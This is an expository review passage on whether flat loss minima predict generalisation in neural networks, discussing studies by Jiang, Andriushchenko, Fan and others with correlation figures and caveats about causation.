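The strongest evidence that flatter minima generalise better comes from *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (2019), for which Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues trained more than 10,000 convolutional networks. Their main analysis used 2,187 networks trained on CIFAR-10. They varied seven settings, such as learning rate, depth and dropout, giving each three values and training one network for every combination. They stopped every run at about the same training loss, so that differences in loss would not explain the results.

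They calculated how well each measure ranked the networks by generalisation gap, the difference between test and training error. A Kendall correlation of 1 means every pair is in the right order, and 0 means the ranking is no better than chance. For the last column, they calculated the correlation while changing one setting at a time, then averaged over the seven settings.

| Measure | All networks | One setting at a time |
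|---|---|---|
| Worst-case sharpness, scaled to the weights | 0.484 | 0.516 |
| Average-case sharpness, scaled to the weights | 0.365 | 0.315 |
| Path norm (total strength of all paths through the network) | 0.373 | 0.311 |
| Minibatch gradient variance at the end of training | 0.311 | 0.292 |
| Number of weights | −0.175 | −0.154 |
| True gap plus random noise of 2 percentage points | 0.714 | 0.487 |

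A correlation of 0.484 means that worst-case sharpness ranked about 74% of pairs correctly. Average-case sharpness, which is closer to what Gaussian smoothing reduces, did no better than the path norm. Pittorino and colleagues call average-case sharpness "local energy" and cite Jiang and colleagues as evidence that it is among the best predictors of generalisation, but the table only moderately supports that claim. When only dropout changed, average-case sharpness had a correlation of −0.215 with the generalisation gap.

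These correlations do not establish that flatness causes good generalisation, because a setting such as the learning rate could affect both. Jiang and colleagues include a test for this, but call their approach only a small step towards identifying causes. They also left out data augmentation, because many networks trained with it could not reach the required training loss.

Andriushchenko and colleagues found little or no relationship in more modern settings. They compared only networks with the same architecture and training set:

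- For 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet, with test errors from 21.8% to 37.2%, the correlation between sharpness and test error was close to zero or negative.
- For 72 versions of CLIP, a pretrained image model, sharpness did not predict error on ImageNet. On sketches and other unusual images, the flatter networks did worse.
- For 50 copies of the language model BERT, fine-tuned with different random seeds, the correlation never exceeded 0.04. On one of the tests, their errors ranged from 45% to 95%.

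The learning rate explains part of this. High learning rates produced flatter networks in these experiments, but in fine-tuning they also damaged the features that CLIP had learned in pretraining. Flatness was therefore correlated with worse results on unusual images.

To check whether the larger models and datasets were responsible, they also trained 200 ResNet-18s and 200 small vision transformers on CIFAR-10, keeping only those with at most 1% training error. Among ResNets with the same augmentation settings, flatter networks had clearly lower test error. This is compatible with the result of Jiang and colleagues, whose networks all trained without augmentation. Across all the ResNets, the correlation between sharpness and test error was 0.30 with one version of adaptive sharpness and −0.36 with another. For the transformers, it was as low as −0.68.

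### Studies from 2025 and 2026

Recent studies also find that the answer depends on how the networks differ. Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025), in *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, trained image classifiers with and without weight decay, data augmentation and SAM. The regularised networks often generalised better but were sharper, even by measures unaffected by rescaling between layers. Flatness was associated with a small generalisation gap among the unregularised networks, but not among those trained with both augmentation and SAM.

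Part of that sharpness may reflect a higher training loss. Mason-Williams and colleagues' measures do not normalise the outputs, so a network can look flat just because it fits its training images very confidently. Regularisation usually prevents such a close fit. A comparison at equal training loss or with normalised outputs would show how much of the effect remains.

Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, varied the amount of data instead. They trained networks on small and large parts of MNIST and CIFAR-10, then compared the volumes of the resulting minima on the loss surface of the small part. To estimate each volume, they moved away from the minimum in 500 random directions, scaled to the size of the network's filters, and recorded how far they could go before the loss reached 0.1. The minima found with more data had much smaller volumes on this surface but generalised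 far better.

They also trained networks on the small part plus some wrongly labelled images, and the resulting minima were smaller too but generalised worse. The two experiments suggest that most sharp minima are bad and a few are excellent. Flatness is still a reasonable guide for a method that has only the small dataset, because looking for sharp minima would mostly find bad ones. But the flattest minimum is not the best one, and a Gibbs sampler would rarely find the excellent sharp ones because their volumes are small.

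The volume estimates are rough, because in high dimensions a single long direction can dominate the average. Fan and colleagues argue that the differences are too large for this to matter on MNIST and CIFAR-10, where every random direction reached further from the small-data minima. The evidence is less consistent on grokking, in which a network memorises its training data long before it generalises. Fan and colleagues found that the network moves from a flat minimum to a sharp one. However, Mason-Williams and colleagues cite an experiment by Han and colleagues (2025) in which preventing a network from becoming flatter delayed generalisation.

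Other recent work is more favourable to flatness. Ghosh and colleagues found that training with random weight perturbations gave lower curvature and higher test accuracy than gradient descent on all three of their CIFAR-10 networks. *Rényi Sharpness* (2025) proposes a new measure of sharpness and reports that it correlates strongly with generalisation, but also cites a 2023 result that some of the flattest possible models do not generalise. *Flatness and Generalization* (2026) points out that any guarantee covering all minima with a Hessian trace below some threshold becomes vacuous when the threshold is large enough.

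*Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, a review from November 2026, calls the relationship between flatness and generalisation subtle but concludes that the evidence supports the flat-minima view overall. One of its arguments is that SGD finds flatter solutions than full-batch gradient descent at the same learning rate. This doesn't establish that SGD's solutions generalise because they are flat. The studies that vary augmentation, regularisation or data test this more directly, and in them the flatter network is often not the better one. A flatter solution from Entropy-SGD or a Langevin sampler is therefore not evidence of better generalisation unless its measured test error is also lower.
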